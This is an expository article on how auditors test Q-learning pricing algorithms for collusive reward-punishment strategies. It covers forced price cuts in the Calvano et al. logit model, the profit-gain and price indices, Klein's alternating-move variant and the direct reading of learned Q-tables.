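# Testing learned pricing policies for reward-punishment strategies by forcing price deviations

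## Price competition, learned pricing policies and punishment

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a firm's prices. Some pricing algorithms follow a rule that a programmer wrote. Others learn by trying prices, recording the profit that follows, and gradually favouring the more profitable ones. When economists let two learning algorithms compete in a simulated market, both often end up charging far more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to cooperate and they exchange no messages.

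A pricing policy is the rule a trained algorithm uses to set its next price from what it observes, usually last period's prices. Researchers disagree about what keeps two learned policies at high prices. One possible explanation is a reward-punishment strategy, in which each policy prices high as long as the other does and responds to a price cut with low prices of its own. An auditor who has the trained policies can look for this strategy by forcing one firm to cut its price in simulation and recording what both policies charge next, or by reading the policies directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) forced such a cut, saw prices drop and recover, and concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish. Other researchers have since contested that interpretation.

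### Why high prices alone do not show collusion

Under competition, each firm charges the price that earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. These prices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its price alone. All the firms would earn more if they raised their prices together. But each could then earn still more by undercutting the others, so the higher prices won't last unless something keeps firms from undercutting.

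Prices can be above the competitive level without collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a government that imposes a price floor above that level. He therefore defines collusion by the strategies behind the prices. Firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. Harrington compares this reward-punishment scheme to a contract that no court enforces. The punishment must be severe enough that a firm earns more by complying than by cutting its price. It must also be credible, meaning that the firms imposing it find it in their own interest to carry it out.

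Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition for a practical reason. If prices are high only because an algorithm has failed to notice that a price cut would raise its profit, its owner is losing money and will probably replace it. The owner has no such reason to replace it if the rival's response would wipe out the gain from a cut. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, whose learning algorithms held back output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and took no account of future profit. Such algorithms cannot punish a rival, and they produced less than algorithms with memory and foresight, which suggests that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

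Not everyone accepts this narrow definition. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) quotes a broader one from Abada and co-authors, which covers any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the definition as still under debate and separates collusion through reward and punishment from "spurious" collusion, in which algorithms charge high prices but have no means of punishing. The broad definition is reasonable for measuring harm, because customers pay the same either way, but forced price cuts can only help decide whether the narrow definition applies.

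### The standard model

Much of the evidence comes from one small market, the baseline model of Calvano and colleagues. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and choose their prices simultaneously, period after period. Each unit costs a firm c = 1 to make. Customers divide between the two products and buying nothing, according to the logit formula, a common way of describing choice among alternatives. Firm 1 sells

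q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − c) × q₁. The formula for firm 2 is the mirror image. The number a = 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the 1 in the denominator for the option of buying nothing. The number μ = 0.25 describes how different the products are in customers' eyes; the smaller it is, the more customers a small price difference moves.

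*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, 1.4729, each firm earns 0.2229 per period. At the monopoly price, 1.9250, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, each firm earns 0.3375, or 51 percent more. The firms sell less at the monopoly price but earn more on each sale. By the logit formula, about 27 percent of customers buy nothing at that price, compared with about 6 percent at the Nash price.

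The algorithms choose from a grid of 15 equally spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The grid extends a little below the Nash price and a little above the monopoly price, but neither of these two prices lies exactly on it. The firms discount future profits with a discount factor δ of 0.95, so a profit of 1 in the next period counts as 0.95 today, and a profit of 1 ten periods away counts as about 0.60.

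### How Q-learning produces a pricing policy

The algorithms in this model use Q-learning, a method from 1989 that suits the purpose because an outsider can inspect everything it has learned. Each firm's algorithm keeps a Q-table. Each row is a state, defined by the pair of prices the two firms charged last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 rows. The columns are the 15 prices the firm could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries is an estimate of the long-run discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the price with the highest estimate in every later period. Calvano and colleagues initially fill the table with the profits a firm could expect if its rival always priced at random.

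In each period the algorithm finds the row for the current state. With probability ε it explores, which means that it picks one of the 15 prices at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry in the row. Both firms' prices take effect, the firm collects a profit π, and the two new prices become the next state, s′. The algorithm then corrects one entry, the one for the state s it was in and the price p it charged:

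new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × highest entry in row s′ ]

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose the entry is 6.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the highest entry in the next row is 6.20. The experience gives a value of 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.19, or about 6.03. Q-learning is slow because each update leaves the other 3,374 entries unchanged.

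The probability that the algorithm explores by pricing at random falls over time according to ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods. With β at 0.000004, as in the main experiment, this probability is about two thirds after 100,000 periods and less than 2 percent after a million. Through random exploration alone, the algorithm visits each entry about 20 times on average.

The update rule has no term for the rival's profit, an agreement or punishment. If a trained policy sets low prices after a price cut, it does so because low prices ended up with the highest entries in the table rows for those states. Saying that a policy "punishes" a price cut is shorthand for this.

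Q-learning provably finds the best policy under certain conditions when a single learner faces an unchanging environment. The proof does not extend to two learning firms, because each is part of the other's environment and both keep changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore used a practical test, stopping a run once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all runs met this test, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

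An auditor can then freeze the tables by switching off both learning and exploration. A frozen policy is a list of 225 states with one price for each. When two frozen policies play each other, the starting pair of prices determines every later pair, and because there are only 225 possible pairs, the sequence must eventually repeat. The price pair, or cycle of price pairs, that it settles into is called an attractor. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, 64 percent of runs ended in constant prices, and most of the rest ended in a two-period cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that freezing also matches commercial practice, because firms train their policies before using them in a market.

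### Two scales for how high prices are

Researchers report their results on one of two scales, and confusingly both go by the name "collusion index". The profit gain, written Δ, places average profit on a line where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit:

Δ = (average profit − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229)

The price index does the same for the average price:

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

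The price index and the profit gain diverge because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. At a price of 1.699, halfway between the two, the price index is 0.50, but each firm earns about 0.304, a profit gain of about 0.70. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports the same profit gain for this price.

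Overlooking the difference between profit gain and the price index can make similar results seem to conflict. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit gain of 0.85 for their main experiment, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, repeating it with a somewhat different training schedule, report a price index of 0.67. The two sets of algorithms price at nearly the same level. An index of 0.67 means an average price of about 1.775, and two firms that both charged 1.775 in every period would have a profit gain of about 0.86.

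Neither scale measures collusion in Harrington's sense. As den Boer and colleagues point out, two firms that always charged the monopoly price would score the maximum, even though a rival could undercut them indefinitely without being punished. Low scores also need careful interpretation. Two firms that pick prices from the grid at random each earn 0.2799 on average, according to den Boer and colleagues, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.50. Even two firms that price competitively can show a gain of 0.12 if they settle on the grid price just above the Nash price.

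### How punishment keeps prices high

The logic is easiest to see when each firm has only two prices, high (the monopoly price) and low (the Nash price). Den Boer and colleagues work out the profits from the standard model. This is what a firm earns in one period:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm prices high** | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| **Firm prices low** | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

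Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more in the current period by pricing low. But both firms earn more when both price high than when both price low. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the firms met only once, both would price low.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a rival's future prices can depend on what a firm does today. The simplest strategy to exploit this is grim trigger, which prices high until either firm prices low and then prices low for ever. A firm facing it has two options. If it keeps its price high, it earns R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cuts, it earns T once and P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying high is at least as good when

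R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21

The numerator is the one-time gain from cutting the price, and the denominator is the gap between the profit from cutting and the profit under punishment. At the standard discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 6.75 and cutting it is worth 4.60.

With all 15 prices available, the threshold rises to about 0.40, according to Calvano and colleagues. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price no longer has to drop to the Nash price. Its most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns about 0.41 for one period. Substituting 0.41 for T in the formula gives roughly their figure. A discount factor of 0.95 is still well above the threshold.

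Grim trigger is poorly suited to algorithms that explore because it never forgives a price cut. Eventually one algorithm tries a low price at random, and both are then stuck at low prices until they happen to try a high price in the same period. Win-stay lose-shift is more forgiving. A firm using it repeats its last price after a good profit (R or T) and switches after a bad one (S or P). Suppose both firms use it and one cuts its price. The undercut firm earns S and switches to the low price, while the firm that cut earns T and stays low. In the next period both earn P, so both switch back to the high price. The firm that cut has earned T and then P instead of R twice, so the cut is not profitable if T + δP ≤ R + δR, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is about 0.27.

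In two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues, both algorithms ended up playing win-stay lose-shift in 41 percent of runs and grim trigger in 2.4 percent. About 53 percent of runs ended in pairs of strategies that were not an equilibrium. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also uses a simplified market, reports that its most successful algorithms learned win-stay lose-shift.

A strategy can punish a price cut and still fail to deter it. Harrington gives an example of the same one-period punishment in which both firms earn 4 at high prices and 2 at low prices, and a firm that undercuts earns 6 while its rival earns 1. He says the scheme will last if the algorithms give enough weight to future profit, but with these numbers any discounting makes the cut worthwhile. A firm that cuts earns 6 and then 2, while a firm that complies earns 4 in each period, so the totals are equal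 but the firm that cuts gets more of its profit earlier. Whether a response deters depends on the profits in the market as well as on the policy, so an auditor who has seen prices fall after a cut still has to compare the profits from cutting and complying.

Dilip Abreu worked out how to make a short punishment strong enough to deter a firm from departing from a high price. In his stick-and-carrot strategies, both firms respond to a departure with a brief spell of very low prices (the stick) and then return to the high price (the carrot). If a firm refuses to price low during the punishment, the punishment starts again, so even the punished firm gains by taking part. Win-stay lose-shift works similarly on a smaller scale. A firm that prices high when it should price low is undercut, and the period in which both firms price low is still to come. Calvano and colleagues see a resemblance between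 stick-and-carrot strategies and what their algorithms learned, though the algorithms' initial price drop was milder than it could have been and their return to the high price was more gradual.

From this theory Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take two requirements for a punishment scheme. It must respond to departures from a particular price path so that departing is unprofitable, and the firm that carries out the punishment must have no better option. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) assumes that learned collusion has this form, with one path of high prices and a separate punishment path for each firm that might depart from it. The paper bases this assumption on the 2020 experiment, so it is not further evidence that learned collusion has this form.

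When a rival cuts its price, an ordinary competitor often cuts too, simply because a lower price has become the most profitable one. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, doubts that this response should be called punishment, and looks instead for responses that cost the punishing firm money in the short run, since those make sense only as part of a longer plan. The two-price game cannot distinguish these two kinds of response, because the low price is always more profitable in the current period. On the 15-price grid, a policy can cut below its most profitable short-run reply, and an auditor can measure by how much.

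### What access to the policy adds to price records

Someone who sees only market prices has little chance of telling these strategies apart. Here is what four policies charge in the two-price game, depending on what happened in the previous period:

| Policy | Both priced high | Only the rival priced low | Only this firm priced low | Both priced low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | high | high | high | high |
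| Grim trigger | high | low | low | low |
| Win-stay lose-shift | high | low | low | high |
| Always low | low | low | low | low |

If two firms start at high prices and both use the same one of the first three policies, they will charge high prices forever, and their price records will be identical whichever of the three they use. The policies differ only in states that never occur, which economists call off-path states. In the standard model, a pair of policies that has settled on constant prices visits only one of 225 states, so the record doesn't show how the policies would act in the other 224. Price records from real markets are even harder to interpret because costs and demand also change. In Harrington's example, two firms repeatedly raise their prices one after the other, and they may be colluding or may both have faced the same cost increase.

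Investigations of human managers tend to stall at this point, since nobody can look up what a manager would have done. Harrington observes that a pricing algorithm's strategy is "in principle, observable". Eschenbaum and Meylahn make the same point about frozen policies, noting that a price record shows only one path through a policy, whereas an auditor who can query the policy can get its price in any state, including states the market never reached. In the two-price game, two queries are enough to tell the three policies apart. The price after a rival's cut distinguishes "always high" from the two punishing policies, and the price after a low-low period distinguishes grim trigger from win-stay lose-shift.

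Harrington distinguishes two ways to test a pricing algorithm. In static testing, the auditor reads the program without running it. This works for a Q-table because the preferred price in each state is the one with the highest entry in that state's row. In dynamic testing, the auditor feeds in chosen inputs, such as a rival's price cut, and records the prices that come out. Dynamic testing is nearly the only option for neural networks, since their stored numbers do not translate into a readable rule. Harrington also names two obstacles. There may be far too many possible inputs to try, and an algorithm that is still learning may no longer have the policy it had when it set the suspicious prices.

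A pricing policy can be hard to understand even with complete access to it. With two prices per firm there are 256 possible pairs of strategies, and den Boer and colleagues could check every one. With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits. Calvano and colleagues could look up what their algorithms would do in any situation, but they still found the strategies hard to describe because each was a list of 225 responses and the lists varied greatly between runs. They began instead by asking only whether a firm that cut its price would gain from doing so once its rival had responded.

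## Forcing one price cut and tracing the response

An auditor who holds both policies can find out whether a price cut pays by simulating the market twice, once undisturbed and once with the cut, and comparing the profits. Calvano and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Freeze both policies.
2. Let the policies play each other until their prices settle, either at a constant pair or in a repeating cycle.
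3. For one period, override one firm's policy and impose a lower price. The other policy responds only to last period's prices, so it still charges its usual price.
4. Give control back to the first firm's policy. From here on, both firms follow their policies.
5. Record both firms' prices and profits until the prices settle again.
6. Compare the discounted profit of the firm that cut its price with what it would have earned without the cut.

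The firm that cuts its price is the deviator, and the path of prices after the cut is the impulse response. The comparison in the last step is a sum over all periods t = 1, 2, 3, ..., starting with the cut:

net gain = Σ δ^(t−1) × (deviator's profit in period t − its undisturbed profit in period t)

If the sum is negative, the price cut is unprofitable. Repeating the test on the same pair of frozen policies always gives the same result, but every training run produces different policies, so researchers test hundreds of pairs.

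After the cut, the deviator goes back to its own policy, so the test measures whether a single price cut is profitable under that policy. A firm might earn more by following the cut with some other plan, and finding the best plan takes a different method.

### Choosing the cut

The auditor has to decide how deep to make the cut. Calvano and colleagues mainly used the price that earns the deviator the most in that one period, before its rival responds. If both firms charge 1.78, this price is about 1.61. Much deeper cuts are a poor test of deterrence because they can lose money even if the rival ignores them. By the logit formula, a firm that drops from 1.78 to the bottom of the grid, 1.43, earns about 0.319 in that period instead of 0.323. Calvano and colleagues also tried every other price cut on the grid, which takes little computation in a simulation and makes the choice of depth less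 important.

A one-period cut ends before the rival can respond, so a longer cut is needed to see what the rival does while the price is still low. When Calvano and colleagues held the deviator at the Nash price for five periods, the average price path had a similar shape to the one after a one-period cut.

Price cycles complicate the test, and more than a third of the runs in the main experiment ended in one. A cut at the high point of a cycle differs from a cut at the low point, so Calvano and colleagues forced a cut at every point and counted the average result as one observation. The auditor also has to compare each period with the same period of the undisturbed cycle, since prices would have changed even without the cut.

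An average across runs can show a response that no rival made. If half the rivals cut their prices by 0.30 and the other half did nothing, the average cut would be 0.15. Calvano and colleagues therefore also plotted the quartiles and full range of prices in each period, using only runs that had settled on constant prices. Responses varied considerably between runs, especially just after the cut, but a few extreme runs did not produce the drop and recovery. Quartiles for each period do not show the path of any single run, so they cannot establish whether prices typically climb back step by step or jump.

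### What happened after the cut

The main experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, each with a newly trained pair of policies. On average, the rival cut its price sharply in the period after the deviation, and the deviator kept its price low. Both prices then rose gradually to their previous levels. In most cases the episode was over after five to seven periods, and no run produced grim trigger.

Calvano and colleagues report that cutting to the best one-period price was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Their online appendix gives 93.6 percent for the same experiment. The figures probably differ because the first comes from tables that leave out runs ending in price cycles. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same drop and recovery in 1,024 pairs that they trained themselves, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of them. Conjeaud and colleagues, who also ran a version of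 the model with only four prices, likewise report that a price cut almost always follows a deviation and that prices then recover.

When both firms settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78, which occurred in almost a fifth of such runs. The table shows what happened on average when one of these firms cut its price. Its prices are calculated from the percentage changes that Calvano and colleagues report.

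| Deviator cuts to | Rival's next price | Deviator's next price | Change in deviator's discounted profit | Share of cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.54 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

Both firms charged around 1.55 in the period after the cut, whether the deviator had lowered its price by 0.04 or to the lowest price on the grid. The starting price also made little difference. Rivals that had been charging 1.97 cut their prices by about 17 to 21 percent, and rivals that had been charging 1.62 cut theirs by about 4 to 8 percent, so nearly all of them ended up between 1.5 and 1.6.

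Cuts of every size were usually unprofitable. Cuts were most often profitable at the edges of the table, where there were few runs. There, 18 percent of cuts from 1.62 to 1.54 were profitable, as were 12 percent of cuts from 1.97 to 1.66. In an earlier version of the table, which Calvano and colleagues presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in 2019, between 89 and 99 percent of cuts were unprofitable.

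### Why the cut does not pay

The logit formula shows where the loss comes from. Suppose both firms charge 1.78. Each sells to 41.4 percent of customers and earns 0.78 × 0.414, or about 0.323. If one firm cuts its price to 1.61 while its rival stays at 1.78, the deviator's share rises to 58.2 percent and it earns 0.61 × 0.582, or about 0.355. In the next period the rival charges 1.54. Deviators on average priced just above their rivals, so suppose the deviator charges 1.58, the next price up on the grid. It then sells to 42.4 percent of customers and earns about 0.246.

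| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit | Undisturbed profit | Discounted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.323 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.246 | 0.323 | −0.073 |

One period of low prices costs the deviator more than twice what it gained. Even if both firms returned to 1.78 in the third period, the deviator would be worse off by about 0.041.

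The recovery takes several periods, so the full loss is larger. An undisturbed firm's discounted profit is 0.323/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.46, which equals 20 periods of profit. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 3 to 4 percent of this total, or between 0.19 and 0.26. Most of the loss therefore accumulates while prices climb back. The deviator gives up 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit to gain about 10 percent. In their replication, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find similar amounts, with an average gain of 0.035 in the period of the cut and a discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards.

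### Is the response more than ordinary competition?

A reward-punishment strategy would make a price cut unprofitable, but the rival's response might have a simpler explanation. Calvano and colleagues considered whether the two policies form a stable system that drifts back to its resting point after any disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. They argue against this using the response to small cuts. When the deviator lowered its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms then charged about 1.55, far below the price the auditor had imposed. A system merely returning to rest would not be expected to move further away first. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and say it makes perfect sense as part of a punishment.

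The argument works against a smooth return, but a Q-table need not be smooth. Q-learning estimates each entry separately, so the preferred prices in neighbouring states can be far apart.

Ordinary undercutting would also produce overshooting. In the standard model, the most profitable one-period reply to a price of 1.74 is about 1.59, and to 1.61 it is about 1.53. A short-sighted competitor would therefore respond to a small cut with a much larger one. After a cut to about 1.61, it would charge almost exactly the 1.54 that the average rival charged in the 2020 experiment. These averages show hardly any of the short-run sacrifice that Dorner looks for in a punishment. The average response in the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso was harsher, down to about 1.47, but by the logit formula, pricing at 1.47 instead of 1.53 against a rival at 1.61 lowers profit in that period by only about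 0.004.

Calvano and colleagues also infer from the deviator's behaviour that its policy anticipates the punishment. When the policy regains control, it keeps its own price low even though the rival's last observed price is still high, and they argue that it would otherwise have no reason to do so. But a firm that expected its rival to stay at 1.78 would also price low, because the most profitable price against 1.78 is about 1.61. Only the remaining gap, between 1.61 and the 1.55 to 1.58 that deviators charged, suggests anticipation, and it amounts to one or two steps on the price grid.

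But short-sighted competition can't be the whole explanation, because a short-sighted firm would have undercut 1.78 to raise its immediate profit. The trained policies charge 1.78 if both firms charged it last period, and a nearly competitive price after either firm deviates. This pattern fits a reward-punishment strategy, but it doesn't by itself show that the low prices are there to protect the high one.

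Calvano and colleagues also compared the harshness of the response with the level of profits. They trained policies with 100 values of the learning rate α and 100 values of the exploration parameter β. Across these combinations, the rival's average percentage price cut had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain, which they read as further evidence of genuine collusion. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because if rivals drop to roughly the same price wherever they start, as they did in the main experiment, those that start higher make larger percentage cuts. The correlation would be more persuasive if the responding price itself were lower where profits are higher, but in the main experiment it was slightly higher.

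### Taking away the means or the motive to punish

Calvano and colleagues also trained algorithms for which punishment could not work, because they had either no memory of past prices or a discount factor of 0, which gives no weight to future profit. If these algorithms still set high prices, as Waltman and Kaymak's had, the high prices in the main experiment might also have come from poor learning.

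Without memory, the average profit gain was 0.185, down from 0.85. Up to 0.12 of the 0.185 may come from the price grid alone. Both firms played the one-period equilibrium in about 27 percent of runs and came close to it in the rest.

With memory, the profit gain fell steadily as the discount factor δ (the weight on future profits) fell, as theory predicts. It was 0.16 at δ = 0.35. However, the decline began at δ well above the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.40.

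When the discount factor δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that δ also changes how fast the algorithms learn. In their account, the relative weight of new information is about α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, that is 0.0075 at the standard discount factor, 0.0975 at δ = 0.35 and 0.15 at δ = 0. Updating that fast can make an algorithm discard what it has learned while its rival is still exploring. They report no separate test of this explanation.

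If their explanation is right, it also weakens the check, because a change in δ that affects learning enough to raise profits at the low end may also have contributed to the fall. The weaker threat of punishment would then not be the only cause. The memory check has a similar weakness. An algorithm without memory has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375, and Calvano and colleagues gave it a faster learning rate and a faster decline in exploration. It settled after about 5,000 periods. Its nearly competitive prices show that Q-learning can find the competitive price in a small problem, but it may still fail to find profitable price cuts in a problem 225 times as large.

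Calvano and colleagues go further. They argue that since the algorithms price competitively when competition is the only equilibrium, high prices in other cases must come from more sophisticated strategies. The checks make this more likely but don't prove it.

### Markets where the cut pays and prices stay high

The online appendix of Calvano and colleagues reports the same forced cut, to the deviator's best one-period price, in many variants of the model. Some of them are in this table:

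| Variant | Profit gain | Rival's price change after the cut | Share of cuts that did not pay | Length of low prices (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.85 | −13% | 94% | 5.7 |
| Three firms | 0.64 | −8% | 88% | 11.7 |
| Four firms | 0.56 | −8% | 90% | 18.4 |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 0.70 | −7% | 99% | 23.3 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 | −13% | 84% | 5.7 |
| Two periods of memory | 0.57 | −3% | 44% | 24.0 |
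| A third firm that enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | −1% | 43% | 9.6 |

In most variants the cut is still unprofitable, and where the immediate response is milder, prices often stay low for longer. In the last two rows, however, rivals barely respond and more than half of the cuts are profitable, yet the profit gain is close to 0.6. Since cutting is profitable in most of these runs, the threat of a response cannot explain why the policies don't do it. They have not learned to. By the standard that Calvano and colleagues set themselves, many of these runs are failures to learn rather than collusion.

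The result for memory is especially hard to reconcile with the punishment account. An algorithm that remembers two periods can use every strategy available to one that remembers a single period, as well as more elaborate punishments, yet it punished less. This is probably because the table grows from 3,375 entries to about 759,000 while the amount of exploration stays the same. Calvano and colleagues say that more exploration restores some of the lost profit gain.

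When demand is random, the auditor should use the same sequence of demand shocks in the simulations with and without the price cut. Otherwise, the difference in profit mixes the effect of the cut with luck. In the appendix, demand takes one of three levels in each period, and the algorithms choose prices before they know which. As the swings in demand grow, the share of unprofitable price cuts falls from 92 to 84 percent, and the profit gain falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

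These shocks hit both firms at once. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand, which they regard as an important gap. When a firm's costs can fall without its rival knowing, a lower price may reflect lower costs or a departure from the high price, and it is unclear how the rival should respond. A test that forces a price cut in such a market would have to specify the firm's cost level, since the same price could be a deviation at one cost and normal pricing at another.

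### When firms take turns

In the standard model, firms set prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unrealistic and had two Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two periods. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and the cheaper firm serves the whole market. At a price p, customers buy 1 − p units. The firms choose from seven evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1. Joint profit is highest when both charge 1/2 and earn 0.125 each. Each algorithm's state is only the rival's current price.

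Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game with profits above the competitive benchmark, and in 241 of these both firms charged the joint-profit-maximising price of 1/2. Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs. Prices spiralled downwards and then returned to 1/2 after a few periods, and the firm that made the cut lost more than it had gained.

Klein chose only runs in equilibrium, where no price cut can increase the deviator's profit, so the deviator's loss was expected. The test's new information is the form of the response. It does not cover the runs that were not in equilibrium, where a cut might have been profitable.

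Klein's results also show how an average can mislead. His average price path rises back gradually, much like the one in the 2020 experiment, but in every individual run the price jumped straight back to 1/2 after several periods of low prices. The average looks gradual because the jumps came in different periods.

Punishment is harder to recognise when firms take turns setting prices. In the simultaneous model, the forced cut is over by the time the rival responds, but in Klein's model the low price is still in force, so the rival profits immediately by responding. If one firm cuts its price from 1/2 to 1/3, its rival sells nothing by staying at 1/2, earns 0.111 by matching the cut, and earns 0.139 by undercutting to 1/6. The harshest of these replies is also the most profitable in the short run, so a price war alone is not evidence that the rival gave up profit to punish the deviator.

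Klein also varied the discount factor, from 0.60 upwards. At the lower values the algorithms consistently learned a competitive outcome. Profits rose with the discount factor until it came close to 1, where learning broke down. These findings agree with the 2020 results over the same range, but Klein's tests did not include the low values at which Calvano and colleagues saw profits rise again.

With 25 prices instead of seven, almost none of Klein's runs ended in equilibrium. Most settled into cycles in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one firm, always the same one, bore the cost of jumping back to a high price first. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. Prices in such a market fall and recover without any intervention, so an auditor who forced a cut and looked only at the path afterwards could mistake the normal cycle for a punishment.

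## Reading the learned policy directly

An auditor who reads the policies directly does not have to guess from a price path whether a fall in prices is a response to a deviation or part of a normal cycle. But 225 responses are hard to interpret at once, so it helps to begin with an example with only two prices, where a complete policy fits in a few lines.

### From a Q-table to a graph

Suppose both firms use win-stay lose-shift in the two-price game, with a discount factor of 0.95. If learning had worked perfectly, each firm's Q-table would contain these values:

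| Own last price, rival's last price | Entry for high | Entry for low | Preferred price | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 6.75 | 6.67 | high | high, high |
| high, low | 6.42 | 6.64 | low | low, low |
| low, high | 6.42 | 6.64 | low | low, low |
| low, low | 6.75 | 6.67 | high | high, high |

In each state, the firm prefers the price with the higher entry. To get a reaction function, the auditor fixes the firm's own last price and lists the firm's next price for each price the rival may have charged. This firm matches the rival's last price if its own last price was high, and does the opposite if its own was low.

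The auditor then combines the two firms' policies into a graph. Each state is a point, with one arrow to the state that the firms' preferred prices produce. Here the high-high state points to itself, both mixed states point to low-low, and low-low points to high-high. The only attractor is high-high, and its basin, the set of states from which play leads there, contains all four states.

### Sixteen strategies

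With two prices and four states, a firm has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Each is written as four letters, which give the firm's price in each state in the order of the table. Win-stay lose-shift is HLLH, grim trigger is HLLL, and always pricing low is LLLL. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price, is HLHL.

Den Boer and colleagues found that, for any combination of discount factor and exploration rate, at most three of the 256 strategy pairs are equilibria. In each equilibrium, both firms play the same strategy: win-stay lose-shift, grim trigger or always low. Of the 1,000 pairs they trained, about 41 percent ended at win-stay lose-shift, 2.4 percent at grim trigger, 3.6 percent at always low, and the other 53 percent at none of these equilibria.

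The 53 percent may include pairs that punish deviations. Den Boer and colleagues require each strategy to be a best response in all four states, including states that play never reaches, so a pair can fail because of one bad entry in an unused row. But their simulations also show high prices without a collusive equilibrium. Both firms priced high about 75 percent of the time at the end of training, and the pairs at win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger can account for at most 43 or 44 percentage points of this, so about 30 points must come from other pairs.

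An auditor's findings also depend on when training stopped. Rewarding a rival for high prices is pointless while it still prices at random much of the time. In this experiment, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration probability falls below 0.515, after 6,633 periods, and win-stay lose-shift only below 0.292, after 12,308 periods. Almost no pairs played win-stay lose-shift before then. When exploration faded a hundred times more slowly, 55 percent of pairs reached one of the two collusive equilibria, compared with 1 percent when it faded a hundred times faster.

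Tobias Werner found win-stay lose-shift in a market with more prices. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, 60 simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is at most 4. Production costs nothing, and firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Werner trained algorithms with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, running each combination 1,000 times, and sorted the learned strategies into types.

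For two firms, some version of win-stay lose-shift made up about 34 percent of the strategies. Another 31 percent punished for longer than one period, 19 percent used other one-period punishments, and 9 percent, which Werner calls myopic, used no punishment. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat never appeared.

Werner also selected the 100 best algorithms, as a firm choosing software might. All 100 had learned to charge 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous period, and to charge 1 otherwise. This deters undercutting. When both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 3 serves everyone and earns 180, but earns only 30 in the next period. Over the two periods, it earns 208.5 after discounting, compared with 234 if it had stayed at 4.

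The unanimity is partly due to how Werner ranked the algorithms. He scored each policy by multiplying its average estimated profit across all states by the share of states in which it plays a best response. A policy that cannot return to high prices from some states scores badly, so the ranking favours forgiving strategies. The 34 percent figure is a better guide to what Q-learning typically produces in this market.

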